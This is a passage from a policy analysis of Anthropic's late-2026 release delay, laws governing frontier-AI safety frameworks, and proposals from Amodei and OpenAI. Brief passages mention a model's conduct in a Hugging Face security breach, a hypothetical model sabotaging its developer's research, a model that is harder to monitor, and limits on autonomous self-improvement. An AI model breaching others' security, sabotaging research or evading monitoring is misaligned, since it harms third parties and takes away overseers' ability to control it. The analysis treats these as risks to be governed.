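Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei announced a further delay. News reports disagree about what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was holding back a model's public release for six weeks and limiting employees' use of it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at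 least six weeks.

The difference matters because a company that delays only a release keeps most of its technical progress. Both reports may be partly right, since Amodei described several separate steps. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Neither step delayed training, and Nolan gives different purposes for the training delay: better security for the model's weights and better alignment.

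On either account, Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Six weeks from the announcement is 11 January 2027, so the company had in effect set a date for reviewing its progress. It did not say publicly what progress would satisfy it.

Much work continued. Employees could still make some use of the restricted model, and researchers kept testing it. Anthropic also began experimenting with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones, though Amodei thought the law should eventually require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were working inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

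Anthropic also reassigned staff alongside the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If they stay, the transfers could matter more than the six-week delay, because their work would continue after the model's release. It is too early to say what research they have produced.

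Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no safety incident had prompted it. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Responsible Scaling Policy required it. Public pressure may have contributed. Anthropic had gone public that month, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on its first day of trading. Days before the protest, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several well-known safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and the Axios report on staff doubts was less than a week old. But Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since earlier that autumn, so the latest criticism cannot fully explain the decision.

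### How the company and its critics explained the delay

Amodei considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. He wants developers to slow down enough to get through what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He thinks Anthropic's role is to show that responsible practices are possible and to put pressure on others to copy them. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

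Johnson reported that Amodei would rather see rules block a model's training or release until its safeguards are ready than limit computing power for AI research, because such pauses give developers an incentive to build safer technology. Anthropic made the same argument for its own promise in 2023. Nine months after the company withdrew that promise, its chief executive still thought the threat of a halt would lead developers to do safety work, provided that it applied to all of them.

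Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the wider strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to set a good example, and that it encourages others to copy the racing as well as the example. He considered this a poor trade because he thought Anthropic's best practices were still "woefully inadequate". He also worried that job candidates might praise a safety practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. He accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but said that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

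OpenAI published a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both companies now talk about "pacing" AI development. Mills and Sabin had observed in September that this was a blander word than "pausing", and that neither company was stopping.

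### Would a company pause alone?

In February, Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's old one, and Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic would ever pause for long at significant cost. Since August, companies have shown that they will stop some work without a law or an agreement requiring it, but this does not yet show that either of them was wrong.

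Most of the pauses were short. OpenAI stopped its main reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic plans a delay of six weeks. A developer whose security work was running six months late would need to wait more than four times as long as Anthropic plans to. The pauses were also partial, since both companies continued other training and kept selling their existing models. OpenAI released its most capable model at the end of its slowdown.

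In August, neither company was really pausing alone, because its main rival stopped similar work within a few weeks. Anthropic's November delay is closer to pausing alone, but Amodei indicated that the company would not stand by while competitors passed it, according to Johnson. He hoped the delay would lead other developers to support a wider slowdown. If they do not, Anthropic will have to decide in January whether to keep waiting.

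The cost of pausing is hard to measure. Karnofsky had expected a company that paused to lose favour with investors, but Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement. Investors may have thought that a short delay would protect the company from an expensive accident. They may also have been reacting to unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what a six-month pause would cost, because customers would have time to leave.

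OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence against Karnofsky's prediction, because the company restricted work on the model as soon as it suspected a Critical rating and tied those restrictions to its framework. It is uncertain how much the restrictions slowed OpenAI down, because the Hugging Face incident had already interrupted much of the same work. A clearer test would be whether a company with no recent incident holds back its model when a required safeguard is months away and a rival is releasing one of its own.

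## Laws on changing a safety framework, and proposals for a common rule

California law now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice goes further by barring developers that follow it from proceeding when they judge the risk unacceptable. In the second half of 2026, both companies asked for stronger rules that would bind their rivals as well as themselves.

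### What the rules require

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

*California SB 53* (2025), included in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds and how the company applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. If the company makes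 a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same wording. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. New York will also have an office that can make rules and demand extra reports. Companies must file a statement with it before they develop or run large models in the state, but the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

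Independent experts drafted the safety chapter of the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for the most advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
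| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| The company's own framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it | Implement it and give regulators an unredacted copy |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Record how and why it changed; give regulators the update within five business days |
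| Unacceptable risk | No ban on proceeding | No ban on proceeding | Do not proceed with development, release or use |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fines are for breaking the AI Act itself. For a company with yearly revenue of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. California's maximum for a single violation is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company it classes as "large", and a smaller share for bigger companies.

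### How a company can comply by rewriting its framework

SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards but does not set a minimum for either. A company that finds one of its own requirements too hard to meet can therefore change the requirement first and then comply with it.

The developer in the earlier example, whose security work would finish six months too late, could remove one class of attacker from its security standard in month 11. If it published the new version with its reasons, it could release the model in month 12 and comply fully with its own framework. The statute doesn't set how good the reasons must be. Because the 30 days run from the date of the change, the company could start relying on the weaker standard before explaining it. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it released the model.

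The duty to justify changes has some value. Anthropic did not list its wider exception for competitors among the notable changes of October 2024, and OpenAI left the removal of one of its Critical criteria for weapons out of its April 2025 change log. Both companies would now have to give the public a reason for such a change if it were material and the law covered the document.

That second condition matters because Anthropic has two documents. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, covering cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and said it might go beyond the law or differ from it. When Anthropic removed the promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy two months later, that did not change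 the compliance framework.

This separation may not hold up legally. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that description. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy in February 2026 without explanation. If the policy counts as a framework, Anthropic should have published a justification for that change.

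OpenAI has a separate document for regulators, its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The Midas Project's earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the Preparedness Framework. A company with two documents could answer such a complaint by arguing that it had broken only its voluntary policy. But SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, including public statements about either document. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

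Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. This protection could help outsiders learn of a breach, but it does not cover every engineer who might notice one.

California has not announced a decision on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. New York cannot enforce its law until January. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the European Commission's powers, but the Commission has had these powers for only four months.

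### What the European code adds

The European code comes closest to turning the promise to pause into a legal expectation. Its signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, then reassess the risks before going ahead.

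Each signatory decides what counts as acceptable risk, but the code limits that choice. For each main risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers, including at least one its model has not reached, and describe in general terms the safeguards each tier would require. OpenAI had no published standard for Critical models when Astra approached that level, and Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 safeguards. Under the code, a developer should have at least outlined the safeguards for a tier before its model reaches it. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case tests are unreliable or safeguards fail.

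If the developer with the late security team had signed the code, it could still amend its standard in month 11. But it would have to explain to the EU's AI Office why the risk remained acceptable with the weaker protection, and under what conditions it would no longer be acceptable. The AI Office could disagree, but how much this constrains a company depends on whether regulators have the expertise and the will to challenge it.

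The code allows comparisons with other models in limited cases. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning, which resembles that of OpenAI's competitor clause, is that a thief gains little by stealing a model that is weaker than a free one. But the exemption avoids a flaw in OpenAI's clause, which could apply even if OpenAI's model was much more capable than its rival's. The exemption gives no method for comparing two models when one is better at biology and the other at hacking.

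A signatory can also do less work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. For instance, it need not give outside evaluators free access to the model for monitoring after release. The signatory must show regulators that the reference model qualifies as safe, so a rival's dangerous model would not count. The commitment on acceptable risk makes no exception for signatories whose competitors are careless.

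### OpenAI's request to California

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed another gap in SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report it. Companies have to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the events the law lists under that term involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. In August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI originally opposed SB 53, and it was the first major developer to call for changes to the law.

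Its proposal would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. This would set a minimum for one safeguard, and a company could not remove that minimum by editing its framework. The requirement would also have applied to GPT-5.3-Codex regardless of how OpenAI interpreted its own rules about long-range autonomy.

The minimum would be narrow, because OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in but leaves out a model sabotaging its own developer's research. Constantin doesn't say how quickly the monitoring would have to catch an incident, or whether the developer would have to stop training afterwards.

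### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei has asked for progressively stronger laws over 2026. In June, Amodei argued that regulators should treat AI models like aircraft and block or reverse the release of any that fell short of high safety standards. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His essay of 30 November, in which he also announced Anthropic's latest delay, set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in most detail:

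1. Developers would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block its release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
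4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Developers might, for example, have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle applies most directly to a company that lowers its own safeguards. The company could still rewrite its framework, but doing so would not settle whether it could go ahead. The first and third principles would make a weaker safeguard harder to hide but would not prohibit it. The fourth and fifth would give safety researchers more time, though a company could still use it badly.

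Amodei leaves open what risk would be unacceptable and what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. If a regulator had to show that a model was dangerous before blocking it, most models with inconclusive tests would go ahead. The comparison with aircraft suggests that the developer should have to show that the model is safe, as a manufacturer does for a new design. The choice would have mattered for Claude Opus 4.6, whose biology results proved neither danger nor safety. Anthropic's policy from October 2024 to February 2026 put the burden of proof on the company, and a law that put it on the government would be weaker in that respect.

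Amodei argues for legislation on the grounds that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, even if every other developer is careful. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he also calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On that estimate, a company that waited six months for its security team while its rivals continued could lose its whole lead. It would lose less if the same rule delayed its rivals whenever their safeguards were late.

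Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states go further in most areas. Under his proposal, companies that complied with the law would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points. In October, however, he had criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that he did not think it was clearly better than no law. A federal law that replaced SB 53 with a weaker duty would make it easier for a company to lower its safeguards.

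### Rules about the pace of development

Amodei's fifth principle is the least defined. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the term "pacing" was vague and could cover many measures. It supported some preparation but warned against slowing AI lightly, given the benefits of more advanced systems. It also worried that a public backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

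AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* provisionally defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A law based on this definition would need a test for that level and a date or condition for allowing developers to exceed it. If the condition were a set of finished safeguards, the law would work much like Anthropic's 2023 promise, except that a company could not repeal it. If the law set only a date, a developer could wait until then and proceed with unfinished safeguards.

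Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, a goal it set in its Roadmap of 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In the Roadmap, Anthropic wrote that policies meant to stop the release of dangerous models may also need to address how fast research proceeds. Unlike rules on release, rules on the pace of research would also cover models used only inside the company. But Anthropic has not published the framework's rules, and Roadmap goals are not binding, so the plan does not yet prevent the company from lowering any safeguard.

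### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI's proposal is closer in form to the original safety frameworks. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and national standards that fit with international ones. On 30 November, the company proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI's own models might fail it, since the company had recently found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

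OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to help judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and developers can track it throughout the first stage of training. Companies would have to use the same text and count words in the same way for their scores to be comparable. Perplexity is also a poor guide to particular dangers, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to hack without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

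If every developer had to pass the same check, none could lower the standard by rewriting its own framework. But OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence a developer would need to pass. According to the summary, an agreement would also need to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. Without an outside reviewer, each company would decide for itself whether it had passed.

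OpenAI expects the limits to change as confidence in safety improves and human capabilities grow. That is sensible for a new technology, but someone would have to decide when to relax them. If the developers decided together, they could move a threshold for everyone when safeguards were late. No company would be at a disadvantage, so fewer people would have a commercial reason to object.

### Who would be bound

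An American law would not bind developers in China, so it would solve the problem of acting alone only among companies in the United States. Amodei would pair domestic rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits to stop China from using data centres remotely, and better protection against theft. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Mowshowitz agreed that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

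Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass, and that Democrats are unlikely to find enough Republican votes to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may cooperate because they have "seen the consequences of their inaction".
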